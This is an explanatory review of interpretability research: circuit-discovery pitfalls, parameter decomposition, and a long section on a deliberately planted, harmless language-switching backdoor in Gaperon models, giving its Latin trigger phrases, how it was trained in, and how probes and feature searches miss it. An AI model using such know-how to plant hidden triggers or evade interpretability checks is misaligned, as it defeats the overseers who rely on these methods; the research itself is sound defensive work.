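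Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 damaged only the copying rule, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers damaged only the memorised rule. The researchers therefore knew, before they ran circuit discovery, that the two rules relied on different parts of these six models.

The tests detected the difference in all six models. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (transfer efficiency −0.06).

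This control makes the results on word frequency much more convincing, but it is an easy case because each rule applied to half the training prompts and the researchers knew which prompts used which rule. The corrupted prompts also kept the cue, so the score of a component that only detected the cue would have cancelled out.

The main study has limits too. The smallest home-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. But a rule that changes the answer on one prompt in a thousand would affect accuracy by at most 0.1 points. ACDC also makes a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so two bands that use an edge at different positions appear to share it. The study did not look for specialised features inside components. The rarest band had only 97 usable words, too few for the length matching, so the team analysed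 it separately.

### Testing the edges or testing the components

Many studies test a larger circuit than the one they report. ACDC selects individual edges, but a common evaluation method keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges.

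Suppose a head sends its output to 200 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. In an edge-level test, the component on that edge receives the head's clean output and the other 199 receive the corrupted output. In a source-level test, all 200 receive the clean output, even though 199 of those edges are outside the circuit.

Switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raises the universal core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, from about 0.12 to 0.97, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. The core has so much room to improve because it is deliberately incomplete. A full circuit in Pythia-1.4B already scores 0.88 at edge level, so it could gain at most 12 points.

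A source-level test can accidentally leave a rarely triggered mechanism running. If a retained head also carries that mechanism's signal along an edge that the circuit omits, the signal still gets through, and the circuit passes the test even on prompts that contain the trigger.

### Why patching one branch of an OR gate shows nothing

Redundancy explains how circuits with different edges can work equally well. Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out that noising misses a component if another one can deliver the same signal. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a theory of incomplete circuits on this observation.

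Their toy model has two attention heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that feed into one component. Each head sends 1 when active and 0 when ablated. If $x$ is the sum of the two signals, the component outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for an AND gate and $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ for an OR gate. For an ADDER gate, it outputs $x$, and $A_2$ sends 1.5 instead of 1 when active.

| Gate | Both active | Only $A_1$ | Only $A_2$ | Neither | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
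|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 or −1.5 | +1 or +1.5 |

Noising misses the OR heads and denoising misses the AND heads, but both find the ADDER heads.

ACDC does slightly better than single patches because it keeps earlier removals in place. Removing the first OR branch has no effect, but then removing the other changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps the second branch. The order of testing therefore determines which branch is kept. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, also finds one branch. Plain EAP finds neither, because the OR function is flat when both heads are active.

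The study did not test EAP-IG, but its scores can be calculated by hand. With five steps, $x$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. Each branch therefore gets a score of −0.4, which approaches −0.5 with more steps. Exact patching of one branch at a time, which EAP-IG is meant to approximate, gives both branches 0, so the approximation is more informative in this case because it splits the credit between them.

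### Removing the circuit instead of isolating it

A circuit with only $A_1$ is completely faithful to the OR gate, because it outputs 1, as the full gate does. To check whether the circuit is missing anything, Chen and colleagues remove it from the network and leave the rest running. If the circuit contained every route to the output, removing it would eliminate the behaviour. Here $A_2$ still produces an output of 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

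They run each discovery method with noising and with denoising, then combine the results to recover both branches. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They tried this in GPT-2 Small on IOI, greater-than and pronoun-subject agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves".

In the version for the NeurIPS conference, Chen and colleagues report how far the output moves when they remove the circuit, with higher scores indicating a more complete circuit:

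| Method | Score after removing the circuit |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.3 |
| EAP | 1.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.2 |
| Noising and denoising combined | 1.8 |

The combined method also made the circuits more stable. The researchers ran each method 30 times with different random seeds and counted the edges on which two circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising lowered the average count by about 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. We would expect this if some of the variation came from arbitrary choices between OR branches. EAP has the least room to improve because it leaves out both branches every time.

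Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, so this usual test could not have revealed the omission. Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the published IOI circuit and found that almost all the edges into an OR gate came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head.

The gate labels are less reliable. An edge can get the wrong label if the noising and denoising circuits differ in size, so the study keeps them the same size. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme doesn't cover some relationships. An XOR gate, for example, outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is active. Turning one input off when both are active changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does turning one on when both are off. Noising and denoising therefore both find the gate's edges, and the method mislabels them as ADDER edges.

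### Parts that wait for another part to fail

Unlike the branches of an OR gate, which are both active all the time, a backup responds only when the main part stops working. The eight backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit work this way. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated important attention components and found that others compensated by contributing more, a similar response that they called the Hydra effect.

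A backup can be harder to find than an OR branch. Take an invented network with a main part $a$ and a backup $b$:

$$a=s,\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-a),\qquad y=a+b$$

The input $s$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup compares the input with the main part's output and makes up any shortfall.

| Run | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with $a$ noised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
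| Clean, with $b$ noised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with both noised | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with $a$ denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with $b$ denoised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising either part alone has no effect, as with an OR gate. But denoising recovers only $a$, because the backup $b$ has a clean activation of 0 and copying it into the corrupted run changes nothing. Combining noising with denoising would therefore still miss $b$. Patching only the edge from $a$ to the output shows that $a$ matters, because $b$ still receives the clean value of $a$ and stays at 0, so the output falls to 0.

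The circuit $\{a\}$ has a faithfulness of 1. If $a$ is removed while $b$ can still respond, the output stays at 1, so the removal test reveals that $b$ is a backup.

We could call $b$ a rarely triggered mechanism that is triggered when $a$ fails. Ablation makes $a$ fail artificially. Whether $b$ ever affects the model's behaviour in normal use depends on whether some real prompt also makes $a$ fail, which an ablation experiment can't show.

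### Activating a pathway the model does not use

Interventions can also lead to the opposite mistake, where a researcher credits a part with a job it doesn't do. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found this problem when patching a single direction within a component's activation instead of the whole activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

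$$\mathrm{act}_B' = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A-p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far each prompt's activation extends along $v$.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the rest of the network uses only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching the whole activation from A into B has no effect on the output, because it changes only the first number. The second number could affect the output, but it is 0 on both prompts.

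Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The difference $p_A-p_B$ is $\sqrt2$, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. The direction looks as if it carries the information, but the output changed because the patch turned a difference in the disconnected first number into a change in the dormant second one.

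Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction by gradient descent, to find where the model stores the order of the two names. The table shows how much patching lowered the model's preference for the right name, where a value above 100% reverses the preference on average:

| What they patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
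|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction fails two checks that the residual stream direction passes. It loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. A direction with a strong effect could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so an effect on the output isn't by itself evidence that a layer has learned anything about the task.

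They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They expect it to be common wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the information and could write the relevant signal, even though it normally plays no part in the task. They advise searching in the residual stream, where no other route can bypass the patch, and checking which components write to and read from the direction.

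In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, and that the examples found in practice were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. (Geiger is also an author of the original paper.) The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion, but the −8% in the table doesn't depend on that definition and is a good reason to doubt that this MLP block normally supplies the information about name order.

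Makelov and colleagues define "dormant" relative to a distribution of prompts, so a pathway that is dormant on IOI sentences might be active on others. Forcing $h_2$ to 0.5 in the earlier invented network also activates a dormant unit, but in that network a real trigger would activate the unit too.

### Telling a missed mechanism from an interchangeable one

The best evidence for a missed mechanism is a natural input on which the circuit and the model disagree, together with a part outside the circuit that removes the disagreement when researchers restore its clean activation. Removing the circuit from the model then shows whether there is another route to the ordinary answer. The invented examples would give these results:

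| Part missing from the circuit | Does restoring it correct the circuit on some natural input? | Does the ordinary behaviour survive removal of the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely triggered mechanism | Yes, on an input with the trigger | No |
| Other branch of an OR gate | No | Yes |
| Backup | Only if some input makes the main part fail | Yes |
| Pathway that no input activates | No | No |

Both tests should be done at the level of edges, and researchers need several runs on the same data to know how much circuits vary by chance. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to show a real difference. The variants that failed to transfer in Rai and colleagues' experiments are better candidates, especially where faithfulness fell sharply.

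A "no" in the middle column is always provisional because it covers only the inputs tested so far. Suppose both branches of an OR gate work on ordinary prompts, but a rare phrase switches off $A_2$. The full model still answers correctly through $A_1$. A search on ordinary prompts may keep only one branch, and the circuit scores the same on those prompts whichever branch it keeps. But if it keeps only $A_2$, it fails when the phrase appears.

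Researchers could therefore look for triggers by running interchangeable circuits on a wide range of text and examining the inputs where they disagree. In the copying study's four larger models, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of examples. Pairs from the same word-frequency band agreed slightly less often than pairs from different bands, so word frequency does not explain the disagreements.

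## Language models with a planted trigger phrase

Running circuits on a wide range of text might expose a trigger, but if it doesn't, researchers can't tell whether the model has one. The Gaperon models avoid this problem because their trigger is known. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe training them to switch from English to another language whenever three particular Latin words appear. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. Godey and colleagues planted this one, which is harmless, so that others could study it. Three studies published in 2026 trace how it works inside the models.

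### The phrases and how reliably they work

Godey and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of English text, French text and code. They mixed in 25,600 samples for a French trigger and 25,600 for a German one. Each sample begins in English, contains the trigger and continues in the other language. For example, one sample has a sentence about software for analysing "large volumes", followed by the trigger and then "de données". *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one as "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". Each sample was used once in training each model, so a trigger appeared about once in every 40 to 80 million tokens.

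To test the triggers, Godey and colleagues used 1,000 English documents that were not in the training data and counted how often the model switched language:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

(The later studies call the smallest model 1B.)

The French trigger works on more inputs than the exact phrase. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested its three words in every possible order. In the 8B model, four of the five new orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When they instead scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. If a researcher had used the reordered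 words as a trigger-free control, the mechanism would have been active on both sets of inputs, and most of its parts would have cancelled out of the scores.

### Trigger heads and language heads

The first circuit study, from February 2026, covered all three model sizes and used two contrasts. In the trigger contrast, the researchers averaged each attention head's activation over prompts with the real trigger. They patched this average into prompts with a fake trigger and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The language contrast used no triggers. The context was in French, German, Italian or Spanish in the clean prompt and in English in the corrupted prompt, and the continuation was in the clean prompt's language.

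The researchers then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each contrast. For a trigger and its own language, the two lists shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43), depending on the model and the language. This is far above chance, since two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The models also used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German, so the triggers did not cause these heads to help choose the language.

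The two triggers also shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model.

Patching the residual stream at each layer and token position showed where the trigger is represented. The representation settled at the last token of the trigger 7.5 to 25% of the way through the network, depending on the model, and in the first 7.5 to 12.5% of the layers in the 8B model. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its representation first formed at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12. In the 8B model, most of the highest-scoring trigger heads were in the upper third of the network, so they probably pass on or use a signal that earlier layers assembled.

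The researchers concluded that the triggers take over existing language components rather than form new circuits. The German results support this, since disabling the shared heads made both triggered and ordinary German harder for the models to predict. For French in the 8B and 24B models, disabling them had almost no effect on either. The researchers suggest that the models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. If so, the patching experiment found heads that, like one branch of an OR gate, can carry the French signal but may not be needed.

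### From Latin words to French output

In May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues mapped the French trigger in the 8B model in more detail. They put the trigger at the end of English prompts and measured $L$, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise, then restored the clean activation of one part at a time and calculated the recovery. Recovery is scaled like faithfulness, so it is 0% if $L$ stays at its corrupted value and 100% if $L$ returns to its value with the trigger intact.

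The median $L$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a 62% recovery means that restoring one part moved $L$ about 4 units towards French.

They divide the circuit into three phases:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger words into the last trigger token. No single head recovers more than about 3%, and the best ten together recover 20 to 25%.
2. From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that token.
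3. In layer 31, the last layer, the MLP block turns the signal into higher logits for French tokens. Restoring this block alone recovers about 62%.

These percentages are not shares of a whole, because later parts act on the output of earlier ones. In the second phase, restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovers about 22% on average, with large differences between prompts, although Kulumba and colleagues write that no component contributes positively there. Layer 17 is also one of the two layers where blocking attention to the trigger words matters most, and the February study listed one of its heads among the top heads for both triggers. Kulumba and colleagues say the layer's role is unclear.

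The results for the early layers depend on how the prompts are corrupted. Replacing the trigger with noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with common English words instead. Most of the results hardly changed, but restoring the residual stream at the last trigger token in layer 3 recovered 47% with English words and only 1% with noise. They explain that noise at the earlier trigger tokens also disrupts the heads in the next few layers, so these heads can't use the restored signal. Much of the trigger signal may therefore reach the last token earlier than the first experiment suggested.

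### How narrow and how hidden is the path?

Kulumba and colleagues call the last trigger token a serial bottleneck. When they replaced the whole residual stream at this token with its corrupted version, at any layer, the preference for French disappeared. With English words as the replacement, the swap removed about 95% of the effect.

This result is almost guaranteed in the last few layers. The last trigger token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, so replacing everything there removes nearly all the information behind the prediction. The result for the middle layers is more informative, because heads after those layers could in principle have read the trigger words again from their original positions, but they did not restore the French output. The intervention is also so blunt that it can make the model produce nonsense, and Kulumba and colleagues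 did not measure how much it harms the model's ordinary French.

They also tested whether the trigger signal resembles ordinary French inside the model. They trained a linear probe at every layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. Each probe is a simple classifier that uses an activation to estimate the probability that the text is French. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English between layers 17 and 26 and as French at the last layer.

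Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal that is at right angles to the model's usual language direction, but their follow-up experiment weakens this interpretation. They calculated the direction from English to French for each of the 30 pairs and found that the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is hardest to detect, there was no stable language direction to compare the signal with. The interpretation is also uncertain because each activation has 4,096 numbers, so many different linear classifiers can separate 60 sentences perfectly, and the one that training finds may ignore directions that matter.

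There is good evidence that, in the middle layers, the last trigger token carries information that makes the model write French, and that a probe trained on ordinary French does not detect it. A researcher who used such a probe to search those layers for unexpected French would miss the trigger.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Patching the whole residual stream can't separate the trigger signal from everything else in it. In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues tried to do so with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

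$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction called a feature, $h_j$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. On any one token, nearly all the $h_j$ are zero.

They first looked for features that were active at the end of triggered prompts but not on requests to translate into the same language or on ordinary training text. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether the best detectors also controlled the output. In the ablation test, they set the features to zero on triggered prompts and measured how far the rate of switching fell. In the steering test, they added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched.

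In layer 15 of the 8B model, the best results at each site were:

| Where the features came from | Best F1, both triggers | French after steering | Fall in French after ablation | Fall in German after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three sites had perfect detectors, but only features from the residual stream had much control over the language. A feature can therefore be active exactly when the trigger is present without causing the switch. In the dictionary with the strongest French results, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each, so its activity shows that a trigger is present but not which language will follow.

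Features near the output can also be misleading. In layer 31, gradient scores ranked the candidate features among the most important on most prompts, but steering them almost never produced French, and disabling them didn't stop the switch. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a switch that has already been determined.

The study also shows how the amount of triggered text affects what a method learns. One set of autoencoders was trained on text in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and for another set the researchers raised the share to about 1%. The results for the main type of autoencoder in layer 15 were:

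| Triggered examples | Median F1, French | Best fall after ablation, French | Median F1, German | Best fall after ablation, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.32 | 38 points | 0.70 | 2 points |
| 1% | 1.00 | 79 points | 1.00 | 92 points |

At 0.02%, the search found good detectors of the German trigger but almost no way to suppress it. The language model had not changed, so the mechanism was the same in both cases.

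### Does the trigger reuse existing machinery?

The February study emphasises reuse, whereas Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a separate path, but both conclusions can hold if the trigger has its own recognition stage and shares the later stages with ordinary language processing. Responding to the trigger requires some way to recognise three Latin words, but a second mechanism for writing French would be redundant.

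The evidence for this division is uneven. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads is direct evidence of reuse, but four to seven of the top ten trigger heads were not on the list of language heads. A shared head may also send different signals for the trigger than for natural text. In the 8B model, the average output of the most strongly shared head on the French trigger had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with its output on natural French, where 1 would mean that the two pointed in the same direction.

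Kulumba and colleagues say that the last MLP block handles the trigger signal and natural French in the same way. However, they used natural French only to compare activations and did not patch the MLP block on French prompts. Their evidence shows that a probe classifies triggered text as French by the end of the network, but not that the same computation handles triggered text and natural French. Antoun and colleagues decomposed MLP outputs in layers 15 and 26 of this model but not in layer 31, so their work does not settle the question.

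The features are evidence for a partly separate recognition stage, since the best detectors respond to the trigger but not to translation requests. In the 8B model, 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature that detected both the French and German triggers with an F1 of at least 0.8. The 1B model had no such features.

A different kind of experiment suggests that some of the shared machinery is not specific to language. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight triggers in Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model to ignore one at a time. Training it to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one, and so did training it to ignore triggers that changed the text to upper or lower case. Training on text without triggers had no such effect. But triggers that produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly still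 worked after the model learned to ignore the other kinds. Whether triggers share machinery may therefore depend on what they make the model do.

### Including a head without finding its role

The February study's language contrast contained no triggers, so it also shows what a search on ordinary prompts would find. A researcher using only that contrast would have found three to six of the ten most important trigger heads, but no evidence that these heads also respond to three Latin words.

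A circuit can therefore include a component without fully identifying its role. Suppose an ordinary circuit contains a head that detects the language of the preceding text and passes this information towards the output. This description is correct for ordinary prompts, but when the trigger is present, the same head may receive its signal from the early heads that recognise the Latin words. The circuit would include the head but not the edges that carry this signal, because those edges score zero on trigger-free prompts, for the same reason that $h_2$ did in the invented network.

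An edge-level test could expose the omission, which a list of heads alone can't reveal. The test would run the ordinary circuit on triggered prompts while the edges outside it carry activations from trigger-free prompts. If the recognition stage is missing, the circuit should continue in English where the full model switches to French. None of the three circuit studies ran this test.

The difference also matters for removing a trigger. Disabling the shared heads could damage ordinary language processing, as it did for German, while disabling a detector may leave the switch intact.

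### No study found the trigger without using it

All three studies used triggered prompts to find the trigger mechanism. The February study and Kulumba et al. compared prompts with and without a working trigger, while Antoun et al. ranked features by how well they detected one.

Antoun and colleagues came closest to a blind search when they trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed every trigger. Some features still detected the triggers well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German in layer 15. Others could steer ordinary prompts into French 91% of the time and German 93%. But the researchers ranked the features using triggered prompts, so they needed the trigger to know which ones to examine. They conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

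The German steering result also casts doubt on one of their explanations. They say most other runs failed to steer the model into German because its training data contained little German. Yet a single feature from the trigger-free dictionary was enough to produce German on most prompts. The other dictionaries may have lacked that feature, or the ranking by trigger detection may have missed it.

The autoencoders that gave these strong steering results also lost most of the triggers' effect. When Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German trigger on none. The lack of triggers in the autoencoder's training text can't be the whole explanation, because some autoencoders trained on trigger-rich text reduced the French rate to zero.

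These studies therefore show that researchers can map a rare circuit once they know its trigger, but not that they can find the circuit without knowing the trigger. Reading the weights might make triggered prompts unnecessary, but these studies didn't test that. Bouger and colleagues propose planting known triggers and then removing them, in the hope that this also removes unknown ones. This might disable an unknown trigger without revealing what it was or how it worked.

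### How far a planted trigger resembles a natural one

A planted trigger is an unusually convenient test case because the researchers know the phrase, can add it to any prompt and can measure the result with a language detector. A rare mechanism that arises in ordinary training may have no single trigger phrase. It may respond to a combination of topic and wording, as the IOI circuit's failures on kisses and necklaces perhaps suggest, and change the output only slightly. Such a mechanism would be harder to map, even if its trigger were known, than one that switches the whole output to French 99% of the time.

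The planted trigger was also taught with 25,600 samples that all paired the same phrase with the same change. Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on Apertus, another family of models, whose training data contained 50 triggered conversations repeated twice. Those triggers did not work reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. A natural pattern that appears only a few times in the training data might likewise produce a weak mechanism or none.

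Switching to French relies on an ability that Gaperon uses constantly, which makes reuse more likely. A mechanism for an unusual task might have much less to reuse. Harmful triggers could also differ, because they may activate behaviour that later safety training normally suppresses. Even within Gaperon, the detailed circuit map covers only French in the 8B model. Kulumba and colleagues could not interpret their German results, although the German trigger works 98.3% of the time in that model.

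## Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations

A mechanism that no prompt triggers has no effect on patching scores, but its weights are still in the model, like the weight of −20 in the small invented network. Parameter decomposition methods split a trained model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, so the pieces must account for every weight, including those that no input in the data has used. Ideally, each piece carries out one mechanism, and the model needs only a few pieces for any one input.

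*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. Its example is the fact that the sky is blue, which a model may store in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights together would form one piece. Removing the piece should change the output on prompts that call for the fact and on no others.

### How a matrix splits into pieces

A transformer's weights form matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of activations. In the newer versions of the method, the matrix $W$ is a sum of simple matrices and a remainder:

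$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\mathsf T}+\Delta$$

Each piece $U_cV_c^{\mathsf T}$ is a rank-one matrix that turns an activation $x$ into $(V_c\cdot x)\,U_c$. Its output is always a multiple of $U_c$, and is zero when $x$ has no component along $V_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces leave out.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, the matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one piece that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into one piece that reads and writes along the diagonal (1, 1) and another that does so along (1, −1). Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either.

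Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, chooses one way to split a weight matrix without using any data. But its pieces must be at right angles to one another, and there can't be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A network may have more mechanisms than that. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces and uses data to look for a split in which each input needs as few of them as possible.

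### From attributions to adversarial masks

Braun and colleagues called their January 2025 version attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output. It then ran the model with only the top $k$ pieces and adjusted them so that the output matched the original network's. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each of its pieces needed as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, including $k$, and nobody would know the right values in advance for a real model.

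In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one pieces, which take far less memory. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a learned quantity called causal importance. The causal importance $g_c(x)$ of a piece is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, it should be possible to ablate the piece by any amount on input $x$ without changing the output, and at 1 it should not be possible to ablate it at all. Small neural networks learn to predict these values. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a mask:

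$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) draws $r_c$ at random, so a piece with an importance of 0.2 gets a mask somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The training objective rewards matching the original output with the masks applied. Giving every piece an importance of 1 would achieve this, so the objective also penalises high importance.

The random masks test many combinations of ablations instead of removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to treat both as important.

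When two pieces are redundant, so that either is enough for the right answer, SPD must protect one of them but can give the other an importance of 0. Because the penalty favours this, SPD may leave out one branch of an OR gate on a given input, as ACDC does. Unlike ACDC, it still keeps that branch's weights in the sum.

The 2026 version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that random masks rarely produce the worst combinations. When the pieces were trained with random masks alone, some masks could still make the output worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the values of $r_c$ that damage the output most, and trains the pieces to withstand them. It sets the importance of $\Delta$ to 0 on every input, so the masks can always remove it, and a penalty keeps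 $\Delta$ small.

VPD also adds a penalty on how often a piece is important. Without it, nothing in training favors separating two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit into one rank-one piece. If a piece is fully important at a fraction $f$ of the $N$ token positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $f\log_2(1+Nf)$. With $N$ = 32,768, this expression is 7.0 for a piece that is fully important at half of the positions and totals 6.5 for two pieces that are each fully important at a quarter of them, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

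### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. By the end of the decomposition's training, 9,972 of these were "alive", meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. On average, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of the live ones, had an importance above 0 at each token position.

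The table shows how well different sets of pieces predict held-out text. The last column gives the share of its training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
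| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model that keeps only the important pieces performs about as well as the original did after an eighth of its training. Random masks reduce performance less because they leave the unimportant pieces at half strength on average.

Adversarial masks do much more. The longer the optimiser searches, the further the output moves from the original model's:

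| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore badly distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. Suppose that 100 idle pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, in equal numbers. Their contributions cancel, but an optimiser that removes all the negative ones shifts the output by 0.5. To limit this, the test uses the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch, so the optimiser can't tailor them to the noise in one input.

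### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide layer that learns to imitate an MLP block with only a few units active at a time. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks with either VPD's decomposition or transcoders, VPD increased the prediction loss less for a given number of active units. But the comparison was uneven, because VPD trains on the model's final output and transcoders usually train on each layer's output.

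With the same training objective, VPD lost this advantage. When every transcoder received the original model's activations, as in training, the loss rose by about 0.23 for one set of transcoders and by 0.42 for VPD. When each transcoder received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 for the transcoders trained on original activations. These transcoders had learned to work under one set of conditions. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setup, because its pieces still made up the original matrices. The tests changed conditions inside the model but not the kind of text.

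### The princess and her crown

In one case study, Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.586. They kept the pieces fixed and learned new importance values for this one prediction. When they trained these values against random and adversarial masks, 150 pieces remained, but only six remained when they instead removed everything outside the circuit, as in most circuit discovery.

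| Circuit | Probability of "her", circuit only | With random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 pieces | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 pieces | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two pathways. One carries the gender of "princess" to the word "lost" through the attention heads of layer 3. Removing the last piece of this pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

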